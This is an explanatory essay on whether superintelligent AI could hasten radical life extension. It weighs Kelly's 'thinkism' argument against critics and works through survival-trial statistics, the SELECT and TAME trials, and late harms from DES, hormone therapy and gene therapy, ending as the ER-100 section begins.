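# Clinical trials, aging studies and the time limits on radical life extension

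## Kelly's argument that biological experiments cannot be hurried by thought

Radical life extension means lengthening human life far beyond the present maximum of about 120 years. Nobody has yet found a treatment that does this, but some forecasters expect one within decades, mainly because they expect artificial intelligence to overtake human intelligence and then do medical research much faster than people do. How much faster depends on how much of that research is thinking and how much is waiting. The only direct way to learn whether a drug against aging makes people live longer is to give it to people and see when they die, however cleverly the drug is designed. That takes wall-clock time, meaning elapsed calendar time as opposed to thinking, labor or computation.

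Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, that even a superhuman intelligence would have to wait for biological experiments to run. The essay is short and rather breezy, and evaluating its argument requires some basic clinical trial terms.

### How researchers test a treatment in people

Drug developers usually test a drug in three phases before they ask a regulator for a license. In phase 1 they give it to a few dozen volunteers, mainly to find out what dose people can tolerate. In phase 2 they give it to perhaps a few hundred patients and look for early signs that it works. In phase 3 they compare it with a placebo or the standard treatment in hundreds or thousands of people, which normally settles whether the drug is any good.

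The comparison depends on randomization. Chance alone determines who gets the drug and who goes into the control group, which gets a placebo or the usual care. Without randomization, a longevity pill that did nothing could look effective, because people who buy such pills are probably richer and more careful about their health than people who don't, and might well live longer anyway.

Investigators also have to choose an endpoint, the outcome that the trial is designed to measure. For a heart drug it might be a first heart attack. For a drug against aging the obvious endpoint is death, and investigators compare the groups' hazards, meaning the risk of death per unit of time among those still alive. If 20 of 1,000 people in the control group die within a year, their hazard is about 2% a year. If 15 of 1,000 die in the treated group, the hazard there is about 1.5% a year, and the hazard ratio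 (treated over control) is 0.75.

Nobody can calculate these numbers until some people have died, which takes a long time if they are healthy. A biomarker, such as blood pressure or a pattern of blood proteins, is a measurable sign of a biological state. Biomarkers are appealing because they can change within weeks, but a change may not mean that anyone will live longer.

### The scenario Kelly attacks

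Kelly was writing against the idea of the Singularity, a point at which machines smarter than people build still smarter machines and begin solving technical problems very quickly. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge had argued that animals adapt no faster than natural selection works, whereas humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running what-ifs in their heads. Machines that ran such simulations faster still, he wrote, would open a comparable gap between themselves and humans. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects people to "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by 2045.

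Kelly supposes that a smarter-than-human AI turns up on February 12, 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and says "not much" would happen the next day. He contrasts this with a passage from the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that promoted work on such AI. In that passage, the AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how artificial proteins fold in a few hours more, and emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories. Two days later a courier brings it proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building better devices. Kurzweil, who was taking 250 pills a day to reach 2045, would then only have to survive the few years the AI took to cure cancer, heart disease and death.

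Kelly says he greatly admires Kurzweil, but he objects that the scenario rests on confusing intelligence with work. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that a mind can solve any problem simply by thinking smartly enough.

Part of the scenario has since come true in a milder form. In 2020 the AI system AlphaFold 2, which was nowhere near a superintelligence, learned to predict the shapes of many natural proteins from their sequences. But it learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades working out, so both sides can cite it as evidence. A protein designed quickly also still has to be tested. Scientific American described one that the company Generate had designed with AI to block many variants of a virus from entering cells. It did well in the company's own tests, and the next step was to apply to the FDA, the US drug regulator, for clearance to begin testing it in people.

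### Three claims of unequal strength

Kelly begins by arguing that no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading all the scientific literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain the necessary data. He writes, "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data." The logic is hard to fault, but it doesn't establish how much data is missing. Kelly's evidence on that is mostly his strong impression that "tons" is missing.

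Kelly then claims that experiments on living things "take years, or months, or at least days" because nobody can speed up the metabolism of a cell. I think this reason is wrong, even if he is mostly right that the experiments are slow.

Most chemical reactions in a cell finish in well under a second. Damage and disease take decades to build up in a person but only two or three years in a mouse, which has much the same chemistry. The range of durations Kelly gives for experiments is also enormous. A one-day experiment delays nobody, but a ten-year experiment takes 3,650 times as long.

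From the missing data and the slow experiments Kelly concludes that immortality will need "many generations of experiments on living organisms", before anyone even starts on humans, and so cannot follow quickly on superintelligence. Some arithmetic shows what this conclusion rests on. Suppose a research program needs *n* rounds of experiment, each of which has to wait for the results of the one before. Each round takes *w* years of watching and *d* years of everything else, such as design, hiring, permissions and analysis. The program then takes

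*n* × (*w* + *d*) years.

Ten rounds of mouse experiments, each with three years of observation and one year of other work, take 40 years. Eliminating the other work would reduce the total to 30 years. If a better scientist also chose better experiments and needed only two rounds, it would fall to six. Great intelligence can reduce the other work (*d*) and the number of rounds (*n*), but even a single round cannot take less than the observation time (*w*) unless someone finds an outcome that can be observed sooner. Kelly argues mostly about *w*, but his conclusion depends at least as much on *n*, for which he gives no figure.

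Kelly thinks that smarter-than-human AI is possible and may well arrive before 2045, and he has "no doubt" that it would accelerate science. He also expects that people will someday simulate a cell and run the simulation far faster than life. But he argues that someone must still test the simulation, and that the tests can go no faster than the biology being simulated. A program that simulates 40 years of a patient's life in an afternoon shows what its programmers' assumptions imply, but researchers still need real patients to check those assumptions.

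Kelly later reposted the essay on Substack, where a reader objected that with a good enough digital twin (a detailed computer model of a real system) "the experimentation on the model IS the thinking". The reader also acknowledged that a model is not the same as the system it represents, which largely concedes Kelly's point.

A better objection is that the testing may take less time than Kelly implies. Researchers who spend ten years validating a model can then use it on a thousand drugs, provided that those drugs act in ways the validation covered. Sometimes the years have already passed. If a hospital froze blood samples decades ago and kept track of who died, a scientist can check a new predictor of death against them immediately. But the scientist cannot use the old samples to learn the effect of a drug that none of those people took.

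Kelly has also attacked the premise he granted in 2008, that a superintelligence will arrive. In a 2017 essay on The Technium, he listed five assumptions behind the expectation of superhuman AI, including that intelligence can grow without limit, and found no evidence for any of them. The fifth, that an exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems, is what he calls thinkism, and he answers it with his argument that biological experiments take time. He could make that argument even if he granted the other four assumptions, because in it he assumes that a superintelligence already exists.

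### Irreducible and contingent delays

Kelly's other main example is the particle collider. He says that without one, physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new. But physicists wait for a collider because someone has to raise the money, dig the tunnel and build the magnets, and more money or better engineering would shorten the wait. This is a contingent delay, one that is long today because of how people organize and pay for the work, or because they lack some instrument or idea.

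No intelligence, however great, could remove all of the delay, because the experiment itself depends on time passing. To show whether a drug does harm after fifteen years of use, someone must have used it for fifteen years, unless there is a reliable way to tell earlier. Most of the disagreement is about whether such a way exists.

One counterexample is enough to show that a delay is avoidable. If one regulator takes a year to review an application and another reviews it just as carefully in a month, eleven months of that year were unnecessary. The same is true of any time saved when funders add money or staff to a step without making the answer less reliable.

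Showing that a delay is irreducible is much harder, because it means showing that no shortcut exists, and repeated failures show only that nobody has found one yet. It would be strong evidence if two drugs gave identical readings on every early measurement but, ten years later, one had prolonged life and the other had shortened it. No amount of intelligence could have predicted the difference from those readings. A new kind of measurement might have revealed it, so whether a delay is irreducible depends on what people can measure. It also depends on how sure they need to be. A sick 97-year-old can reasonably take a gamble that a regulator should refuse on behalf of millions of healthy people.

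Kelly's case against Kurzweil in particular has a gap. A treatment can work in the person who takes it even if nobody has tested it in a trial. Kurzweil started on his 250 pills without waiting for proof, and something unproven might in principle save him. He would have to be lucky, though, because without trial results nobody can tell the useful treatments from the useless and harmful ones. Researchers who need several rounds of testing to develop a therapy also need the early results to design the later rounds.

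### The reply in *Think Twice*

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, focuses on how much data a given mind needs to reach a given conclusion and whether experiments can run faster than humans are used to. The date comes from a blog copy with no byline. The writer was probably Michael Anissimov, who blogged about the Singularity at the time.

The reply makes a good point about data. People have often had all the pieces of a discovery and failed to put them together. Ancient civilizations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, yet nobody is known to have flown one until 1783. Lenses existed for about two thousand years before anyone built a microscope. The writer adds that minds can sometimes manage with very little information. In one study, half of the respondents recognized Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits. A higher intelligence might therefore learn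 from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to learn.

The Napoleon example is weaker than it looks. Those respondents needed little new data because they had already seen thousands of faces, and presumably many pictures of Napoleon, before they were shown the 42 pixels. The writer chose the balloons and lenses in hindsight, because the existing pieces turned out to be sufficient, so they show only that this sometimes happens. Nobody knows whether today's biology already holds the pieces of a cure for aging. The reply therefore weakens Kelly's claim about missing data by making the shortage look smaller, but it doesn't remove the shortage, and the writer agrees that biology needs experiments.

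*Think Twice* lists four ways to accelerate experimentation: run experiments faster, run them more efficiently, run many at once, and choose the most useful ones. Its best evidence is for running many at once. A robotic system can test 1,536 compounds in one automated cycle, using 23 nanoliters of each, and one can imagine warehouses full of such machines. But 1,536 three-year experiments run side by side still take three years. Parallel work, miniaturization and good choices reduce the number of rounds, or the cost of each, without shortening the time needed to observe the results.

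Only faster experiments would directly answer Kelly's claim, and the reply offers a conjecture that it "should be possible" to build chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes at higher speed. Such a network would be a model, so scientists would have to check it against real cells. The writer grants that physical experiments must verify simulations too, but answers that once scientists have verified one facet of the world, they can run it at millions of times its natural speed. This is the strongest passage in the reply, and it works well where biologists can break a system into parts and check each part quickly. It may work less well for aging, which depends on how the parts of a whole body interact over decades.

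Elsewhere the writer confuses the speed of the observer with the speed of the thing observed, suggesting that a superintelligence might work on a timescale of microseconds rather than months. A mind ten million times faster than a human one could do a great deal of thinking during a ten-year trial, but the trial would still take ten years, which would feel like a hundred million years to that mind.

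The reply uses World War II as its example of innovation speeding up despite slow physical processes. The writer credits six years of war with radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers, and estimates that innovation ran at three to four times its pre-war rate. Even if this account is accurate, the inventions are all machines, and engineers who test a radar set or a rocket soon find out whether it works. The example therefore shows how far money and motivation can cut contingent delays, but it has little bearing on experiments whose results themselves take years to appear.

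The reply is strongest against Kelly's conclusion that immortality must take many generations of experiments. Kelly assumes that scientists would have to understand how cells age. *Think Twice* points out that it might be enough to repair damage faster than it accumulates, which could require much less knowledge. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey also favors this approach. If it works, *n* might be small. *Think Twice* suggests that present biological knowledge could even suffice, but admits that nobody can tell and offers 10% only as an example of a starting estimate. A few pages later, it claims without qualification that superintelligences "will quickly dissolve these challenges".

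When the writer announced *Think Twice* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter agreed that superintelligence would probably be a big deal but thought it worth asking where intelligence helps least. The commenter wrote that as a civilization accelerates, its slowest parts will hold it back. In developing a drug against aging, the slowest part may well be waiting for the control group to age at the normal rate.

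## How many deaths and how many years a survival trial needs

How long investigators must wait depends on how often members of the control group die and how many deaths the comparison requires. Statisticians can estimate both before a trial starts. The wait is much shorter than Kelly's essay suggests for some drugs, but hopelessly long for others.

### How the risk of death rises with age

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz described a regularity that now bears his name. Under the Gompertz law, adult mortality rises exponentially with age, doubling about every eight years. An American of 70 has on average roughly a 2% chance of dying within the year, so the hazard at age *x* is about

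2% × 2^((*x* − 70)/8).

This gives 1% at 62, 4% at 78 and 8% at 86. The law is approximate and holds only for adults. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for 2023 puts a newborn boy's chance of dying within a year at 0.6%, a risk that the formula doesn't reach until age 56.

The law also lets us convert hazard ratios into years. A drug that halved the hazard at every age would give a 70-year-old the mortality of a 62-year-old. A hazard ratio of 0.8 is equivalent to being about two and a half years younger, and 0.9 to a little over one. So even halving everyone's death rate, which no known pill does for healthy people, would fall far short of radical life extension.

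### How many deaths the comparison takes

Suppose that equal numbers of people take a drug and a placebo. If the drug does nothing, the next person to die is equally likely to come from either group. If the hazard ratio is 0.8, the chance that the next death is in the treated group drops to 0.8/1.8, or 44%. The investigators need enough deaths to distinguish 44% from 50%. Enrolling more participants helps only because it makes those deaths come sooner.

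In 1981 the biostatistician David Schoenfeld published the standard formula for the number of deaths a survival trial needs. That number depends on how much error the investigators will accept. By convention they use a 5% two-sided test, so a drug with no effect has a one-in-twenty chance of appearing to help or harm. They also commonly choose 80% power, which gives them an 80% chance of detecting the effect they expect if the drug really has it.

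The derivation is short. The investigators estimate the natural logarithm of the hazard ratio (HR). After *D* deaths, split roughly evenly between the groups, the standard error of that estimate, its typical distance from the truth, is about 2/√*D*. For the result to count as a finding, the estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time. For 80% of trials to clear that bar, the true value must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So

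|ln HR| = (1.96 + 0.84) × 2/√*D*,

and therefore

*D* = 4 × 2.80² / (ln HR)² ≈ 31.4 / (ln HR)².

*The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) gives the same equal-groups form for the logrank test, the usual way of comparing survival in two groups. The worked values below show the number of deaths needed and the person-years (participants multiplied by average years of follow-up) it would take to see them if 2% of the control group died each year.

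| Hazard ratio | Deaths needed | Likely split, treated to control | Person-years at 2% control mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2,830 | 1,340 to 1,490 | 149,000 |
| 0.8 | 630 | 280 to 350 | 35,000 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 22 to 43 | 4,400 |

A drug that cuts mortality by 10% takes more than four times as many deaths to detect as one that cuts it by 20%, because the formula divides by the square of the hazard ratio's logarithm. Higher power also requires more events. In *Empirical comparison of win ratio and joint frailty models* (2025), a heart-failure trial with an expected hazard ratio of about 0.85 needs 1,156 events for 80% power and 1,548 for 90%.

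The formula is an approximation that works best when the groups are the same size. If they aren't, it can make a trial too small or needlessly large, as *Sample size and power calculations for causal inference with time-to-event outcomes* (2026) shows. The formula also assumes that the hazard ratio stays the same throughout the trial, which matters a great deal for anti-aging drugs.

### Replacing years with people

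The formula does not include time. *Event-driven type design for clinical trials with recurrent events* (2026) describes the event-driven design as widely used. In a trial with this design, the investigators fix a target number of events and analyze the results when they reach it. How long that takes depends on how many people they follow and how sick those people are.

For a hazard ratio of 0.8, if 2% of the control group and 1.6% of the treated group die each year, the average death rate is 1.8%, and observing the required 630 deaths takes 35,000 person-years. Investigators can get these by following 3,500 people for ten years, 7,000 for five, or 35,000 for one. In principle, 420,000 people would be enough for a one-month trial. These figures ignore the participants' own aging, which would shorten the longer trials a little. If the drug works at once, most of the wait is therefore a contingent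 delay, which a rich enough sponsor could avoid by paying for a larger trial.

Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug semaglutide, has run a trial much like this. Lincoff (2023) reported the main results of SELECT, which compared weekly injections of semaglutide with a placebo in 17,604 people at 804 sites in 41 countries. All were at least 45 and overweight or obese, and had heart or artery disease or a past stroke, but no diabetes. The outcome was the first heart attack, stroke or death from cardiovascular causes.

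The investigators wanted 90% power to detect a hazard ratio of 0.83. Schoenfeld's formula gives about 1,210 events for this, and they set a minimum of 1,225. They expected 2.2% of the placebo group to have an event each year and the trial to last 59 months, so they calculated that they needed about 17,500 people. They enrolled the first participant in October 2018 and held the last visit in June 2023, a little under five years later. Average follow-up was 39.8 months. There were 569 events in the semaglutide group and 701 in the placebo group, a hazard ratio of 0.80.

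SELECT also came close to being a survival trial. In *The Effect of Semaglutide on Mortality and COVID-19–Related Deaths*, Scirica, Lincoff and colleagues (2024) counted 375 deaths from any cause on semaglutide and 458 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.71 to 0.93. The investigators had planned to test their outcomes in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. The test for cardiovascular deaths narrowly failed, so they never formally tested deaths from any cause, and Scirica and colleagues call that result hypothesis-generating.

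That label is correct under the trial's preset rules. But by the formula, about 710 deaths are enough to detect a hazard ratio of 0.81, and SELECT recorded 833. COVID-19 accounted for some of the difference in deaths between the groups, killing 43 people in the semaglutide group and 65 in the placebo group. Without those deaths, the semaglutide group would have had about 16% fewer deaths than the placebo group instead of 18%.

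SELECT shows that a trial of mortality need not take decades, although journalists and researchers often say that a trial of lifespan would. It was quick partly because its patients were already ill. About 1.6% of the placebo group died each year, even though the patients' average age was only 62. The drug also acted early. Lincoff told Healio (2023) that the two groups' rates of cardiovascular events began to separate "within the first months". If the drug had needed five years to start working, the trial would have ended before the investigators saw any effect.

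Even when a drug acts quickly, a trial needs more deaths if participants stop taking it. In SELECT, 26.7% of the semaglutide group stopped the injections early. The investigators rightly kept counting them in that group, since people who quit may differ from those who persist. If a quarter of participants get no benefit from a drug that would otherwise cut mortality by 20%, the overall hazard ratio rises to about 0.85 and the number of deaths needed almost doubles, from 630 to about 1,190.

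### A drug that slows aging

Unlike semaglutide in SELECT, a drug that slowed aging itself would probably reduce mortality by an amount that grew with time. If people started taking such a drug at 70 and aged at 80% of the normal speed from that day, then after a year they would have aged 0.8 years and would have the mortality of an untreated person 0.2 years younger. By the Gompertz law, that is a reduction of 1.7%. After ten years the gap would be two years and the reduction 16%. The hazard ratio after *t* years is 2^(−0.2*t*/8).

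This drug would be very effective, but its benefit would be almost undetectable in the first year. Schoenfeld's formula still gives a reasonable estimate of the required trial size if one uses the log hazard ratio averaged over all the deaths. The table compares this drug with one that cuts mortality by 20% immediately. In both cases, everyone joins at age 70 with a 2% yearly risk of death, and nobody drops out.

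| Length of trial | People needed if the drug cuts mortality by 20% at once | People needed if the drug slows aging by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34,000 | 20 million |
| 5 years | 5,900 | 133,000 |
| 10 years | 2,500 | 14,000 |

Twenty million is several times the number of 70-year-olds in the United States, so enrolling more people is no longer a practical way to shorten the trial. When a drug's effect grows steadily over time, doubling the length of the trial doubles the average effect, which divides the number of deaths needed by four. It also gives each participant twice as long to die, so the trial needs at most an eighth as many people. For a drug that works at once, doubling the length cuts the number of people by only half or slightly more.

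The investigators could recruit older people instead. At 86 the yearly risk of death is 8%, so deaths occur four times as fast as at 70. But the drug would still take years to produce a difference in survival between the groups, and a treatment that fails at 86 might have worked if people had started it at 60.

Younger people present the opposite problem. Projecting the Gompertz law back from 2% at 70 gives a hazard of about 0.15% at 40. The true American figure is higher, mainly because of accidents and drug overdoses, which an aging drug wouldn't prevent. At 0.15%, even a drug that immediately cut mortality by 20% would take about 470,000 person-years to test, over thirteen times as many as at 70. If the drug slowed aging by 20% instead, people who started it at 40 would have about 40% lower mortality than the control group by 70, an effect that would be easy to detect but would take thirty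 years to grow that large.

### Composite endpoints and the TAME trial

A trial can also collect events faster by counting other outcomes as well as deaths. A composite endpoint combines several outcomes, and a participant usually counts as having an event as soon as any one of them happens. SELECT's combination of heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death is common in heart research. For aging, the best-known proposal is TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin), a trial of a cheap diabetes drug that some observational studies have linked to longer life.

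Nir Barzilai, who studies aging at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York, describes the design in a set of slides, *PHASE III trials*. He wanted to give metformin or a placebo to 3,000 people aged 65 to 79. Some would already have one or two of cardiovascular disease, cancer and mild cognitive impairment. The rest would have none of these but would be at high risk, for instance because they walked slowly. The investigators would measure the time until each person died or received a new diagnosis of cardiovascular disease, cancer, cognitive impairment or dementia. As a secondary outcome, they would record when people became disabled, using tests such as whether they could still climb ten steps.

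*A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5* explains why the planners didn't simply count deaths. Deaths among healthy participants would accumulate too slowly. Sick participants would die sooner, but probably of one dominant disease, so critics could say that the drug treated that disease and not aging.

The first worry is justified. Following 3,000 people for six years yields at most 18,000 person-years. At 2% yearly mortality and a hazard ratio of 0.8, that means about 320 deaths, half the number needed according to Schoenfeld's formula, and a roughly even chance of missing an effect of that size. Mortality would rise somewhat as participants aged, but many volunteers are healthier than average. If 5% of the placebo group had any of the listed events each year, detecting the same hazard ratio would take only 14,000 person-years, which 3,000 people could supply in under five years.

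This works only if the drug delays most of the outcomes on the list. Suppose it cuts deaths by 20%, and the investigators also count an equally common disease that it doesn't affect. Events then occur twice as fast, but the hazard ratio weakens from 0.8 to 0.9, so the trial needs more than four times as many events. It takes about twice as long as it would have if the investigators had counted only deaths. The problem is even worse if the drug prevents one disease and causes another, a danger that *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* also points out.

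A composite also doesn't measure survival alone, because a person who gets a mild diagnosis in year two counts the same as one who dies that year. In the interview *Nir Barzilai*, Barzilai says that TAME would not produce "a single mortality number". Participants might get their diagnoses later but die no later than they would have anyway. That may be acceptable to someone who mainly wants a longer healthspan (the years free of serious disease or disability), but it wouldn't establish that the drug extends life. Specialists also haven't settled on a list of events to include in the composite. *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials* reports that experts liked composites in general but reached no consensus on a primary endpoint.

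TAME's delays have had little to do with biology. According to STAT, a health news outlet, Barzilai and two colleagues got a federal grant in 2013 to plan such a trial. In 2015 they met the FDA, which surprised many people by accepting the idea. *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5* recounts that some officials argued the investigators should have to stop as soon as metformin prevented any single disease. That would have got a useful drug to some patients sooner but left the question about aging unanswered. Barzilai insisted on the full composite.

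Then Barzilai couldn't find the money. Metformin is a generic drug that costs about six cents a dose, so no company stood to profit. The National Institutes of Health offered about $9 million, mostly for work on biomarkers. Adam Neumann, the founder of the office-rental company WeWork, offered to pay for the whole trial, but then his fortune collapsed. In 2022 Barzilai said Hevolution, a Saudi-backed foundation, had committed a third of the cost, but the foundation told STAT it had made no such decision. "I have no credibility anymore," he said, after predicting seven years in a row that the trial was about to start.

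Leslie (2026) reported in March, in the *Science* article *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging*, that TAME had still not begun because it lacked funds. In September, the Italian journalist Montanari (2026), in *Metformina, il farmaco per il diabete*, still described a large trial of metformin against aging as the missing evidence. Barzilai has said that ARPA-H, a US government agency for ambitious medical research, is now handling the project, and that the drug company Eli Lilly plans a similar trial of one of its own drugs, from the same class as semaglutide. He thinks 2,000 people would probably be enough for Lilly's trial.

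A trial that started soon after the 2015 meeting and ran for six years would have finished by about 2022, but it might not have found a benefit. *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5* predicts that metformin will do little for people without diabetes, and says the trial would be useful mainly as a precedent that other companies could follow with the FDA. It quotes de Grey, who also had modest hopes for the drug, as calling the trial "a genuinely good use of 75 million dollars".

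The estimated cost of $50 million to $75 million comes to about $3,000 to $4,000 per person-year, which gives a rough price for the other trials in this section. At that rate, 35,000 person-years would cost between about $100 million and $150 million, which a large drug company can afford. The one-year trial of a drug that slows aging by 20% would cost more than $55 billion, if it could recruit the 20 million volunteers it needs.

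### Watching for survival to 150

More money does not help with the last part of the problem, which is distinguishing a drug that stops aging from one that only sets it back. For example, one drug could give 70-year-olds the mortality of 60-year-olds, after which they age at the normal rate. A second drug could do the same but then stop their aging, so that their yearly risk of death stays at about 0.84% from then on. In a one-year trial of 3,000 people, both would look very effective, with no visible difference between them.

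The two drugs' long-run effects differ greatly. Under the Gompertz law, fewer than one in a thousand people on the first drug would live to 120, while about half of those on the second would live to 150.

Investigators could tell the drugs apart within a decade or so, because mortality would double every eight years in one group and stay flat in the other. But they would know only that mortality stays flat up to the age of about 80. Damage that hardly matters at 80 might kill everyone at 125. Gerontologists still disagree about whether the normal rise in mortality levels off after 105, even though they have some people of that age to study.

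Demographers face a similar problem. To measure the life expectancy of people born this year, they would have to follow them until the last one died. Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026) note in *United States Life Tables, 2024* that building a complete life table this way is usually not feasible. Demographers therefore calculate a period life table, which combines one year's death rates at every age as if a single group had lived through them all.

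A trial could use the same method by enrolling people from 40 to 100 and measuring the death rate at each age for five years. The result would be informative, though a 90-year-old who started the drug at 88 may fare quite differently from one who started at 40. The resulting table would also have no rows above the age of the oldest participant, and nobody alive today is 120. Even if the oldest person in the world started the drug tomorrow and it worked perfectly, the row for age 150 would stay empty for more than thirty years.

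## Slow benefits and late harms

The SELECT trial of semaglutide took under five years partly because the drug began to work within months. Many preventive drugs take longer to help, and some drugs do harm years after people have stopped taking them. Enrolling more participants won't make either effect appear sooner.

### How long preventive drugs take to help

Statins, which lower LDL cholesterol, are the best-measured case. *Lipid-lowering therapy for primary prevention of cardiovascular disease* describes an analysis by Yourman and colleagues of eight trials, with 65,383 adults aged 50 to 75 without known cardiovascular disease. It took 2.5 years of treatment (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 3.4 years) to prevent one major cardiovascular event per 100 people treated, a period researchers call the time to benefit. Similar analyses found a time to benefit of about a year for bisphosphonates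 (one fracture prevented per 100 women with osteoporosis) and nearly three years for intensive blood pressure treatment in people over 60.

Doctors use these figures to decide whether a patient is likely to live long enough to benefit from a drug. A healthy 75-year-old woman can expect to live about 12 more years, but a frail patient of the same age with several diseases may have fewer than five.

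Time to benefit depends partly on patients' baseline risk, as well as on how quickly a treatment acts. Suppose that 2% of untreated people have a heart attack each year and a drug cuts that risk by a quarter from the first day. It prevents half a heart attack per 100 people per year, so if time to benefit is the time needed to prevent one per 100, it is two years, even though the drug worked at once. In patients with an 8% yearly risk, it would be only six months. A larger trial could detect this kind of benefit early.

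The benefit of statins is also delayed. They lower cholesterol within weeks, but the fatty plaques in the arteries have been growing for decades. *In the wake of the Scandinavian Simvastatin Survival Study trial* notes that trial participants usually start treatment between 55 and 70, when silent disease is already advanced. In trials of two to five years, lowering LDL by 1 mmol/l cuts the risk of cardiovascular disease by 22%. People whose genes keep their LDL that much lower from birth have roughly half the usual risk of heart disease. The risk curves for treated and untreated people therefore start almost together and separate slowly.

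When a trial records too few deaths, a drug's effect on survival can seem delayed. In WOSCOPS, a trial of pravastatin in 6,595 middle-aged men, the drug cut heart attacks and coronary deaths by 31% over 4.9 years. *Undertreatment or Overtreatment With Statins* says that deaths from all causes did not fall significantly in that time but did by the ten-year follow-up. The difference had only just missed significance at the end of the original trial, when 135 men had died on placebo and 106 on pravastatin. By Schoenfeld's formula, an effect of that size takes about 500 deaths to detect reliably, so a trial twice as large would probably have found it in five years.

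The same caution applies to STAREE, which tested atorvastatin in nearly 10,000 people aged 70 or over without known cardiovascular disease. Over a median of 5.9 years, the drug lowered the risk of a cardiovascular event by 30%, according to The Medical Letter's *In Brief* (2026). But Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Cholesterin* (2026) reported that it did not lengthen life free of disability. Gesund.at's *Primärprävention jenseits der 70* (2026) reported that the investigators found no evidence of fewer deaths overall. If a quarter of deaths in such a group are cardiovascular and the drug prevents 30% of those, total mortality falls by only 7.5%. Detecting a reduction that small would take more than 5,000 deaths, which is over half of everyone in the trial. The drug may therefore still extend life slightly, but STAREE's results make a large early effect unlikely.

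### The rule of three

Safety is harder to establish than benefit because investigators don't know in advance which harm to look for. Suppose *n* people take a drug and none has a particular serious reaction. If the true risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the risk is no higher than about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. If 3,000 people take a drug without a case of liver failure, the risk could still be as high as one in 1,000.

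Regulators use the same arithmetic. In 1994, the International Council for Harmonisation, which sets common standards for drug regulators, published guideline E1 for drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that are not life-threatening. Under E1, companies should give such a drug to about 1,500 people, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a given serious reaction, the one-year risk of that reaction is probably no higher than 3%.

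These are minimums, and E1 calls for more when there is reason to suspect a late harm or when healthy people will take a drug that helps only a few of them. An anti-aging pill would clearly qualify. If a harm affects none of the 1,500 people studied, its risk could still be 0.2%, which would mean two million people harmed if a billion took the pill.

The rule of three covers only the period that investigators watch. If 3,000 people take a drug for two years with no cancers, the two-year risk is below about one in 1,000. The result would be the same if the drug gave all of them cancer in year ten. Enrolling three million people would tighten the bound on the two-year risk a thousandfold, but it still wouldn't measure the risk in year ten.

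### Three harms that came late

From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors gave diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic estrogen, to a few million pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. That year, Arthur Herbst and two colleagues in Boston reported on eight young women, aged 15 to 22, with a vaginal cancer that doctors had hardly ever seen at that age. Seven of their mothers had taken DES in pregnancy, compared with none of the 32 mothers in the control group. Later studies put the exposed daughters' risk of this cancer at about one in 1,000.

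Researchers in Chicago had already run a large trial of DES. They gave the drug to half of about 1,650 pregnant women and reported in 1953 that it did not prevent miscarriage. The treated women would have had around 420 daughters. Even if the researchers had followed every daughter into her thirties, they would have had only about a one-in-three chance of seeing a single case of the cancer. Doctors found the link because the disease was so rare that eight cases were alarming. If DES had instead caused a common cancer when the daughters were about 60, doctors might have taken decades longer to notice.

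The Women's Health Initiative, an American study, was designed to detect that kind of common disease. It gave 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 either estrogen plus progestin or a placebo. The investigators had planned to treat them for about 8.5 years but stopped in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because the harms outweighed the benefits. Each year, for every 10,000 women, the hormone group had seven more heart attacks or coronary deaths, eight more strokes and eight more invasive breast cancers than the placebo group.

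The harms of the hormone treatment appeared at different speeds. The excess of heart attacks began in the first year. Breast cancer rates were similar in the two groups for about four years, and in the first two years the women on hormones had slightly fewer diagnoses, possibly because the hormones made mammograms harder to read. If a bigger trial had stopped after two years, researchers could have confidently reported that the treatment did not cause breast cancer.

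Gene therapy has produced the clearest recent cases of late harm. Around 2000, doctors in Paris and London treated 20 boys who had been born almost without an immune system. They took out the boys' blood-forming cells, used a virus to insert a working gene, and put the cells back. Most of the boys gained a working immune system. But within about two to six years, five of the 20 developed leukemia, because the virus had inserted itself next to genes that control cell growth and switched them on.

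Developers then built viruses that were less likely to do this. One of the resulting treatments, Skysona, slows a fatal brain disease in boys. When the FDA approved it in 2022, the agency knew of three boys in the trials who had developed a blood cancer. By 2024, seven of the 67 boys in the trials had developed one, between 14 and 92 months after treatment, and in 2025 the FDA put the total at ten.

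The FDA recommends that developers follow patients for 15 years after a gene therapy that inserts itself into chromosomes, and for up to five years after one that uses adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), which mostly stay outside the chromosomes. A company can sell the treatment while the follow-up continues, so patients don't have to wait that long to get it. This is reasonable for a boy with a fatal disease, but a healthy 50-year-old would be taking on an unknown risk for a benefit that is also unproven.

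### ER-100

Partial reprogramming, an anti-aging technique, is now at this stage. In April 2026 a doctor in Glendale, California, injected a gene therapy called ER-100 into the left eye of a man in his early seventies with advanced glaucoma, as Max recounts in *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (2026). It was the first time anyone had tried the technique in a person.

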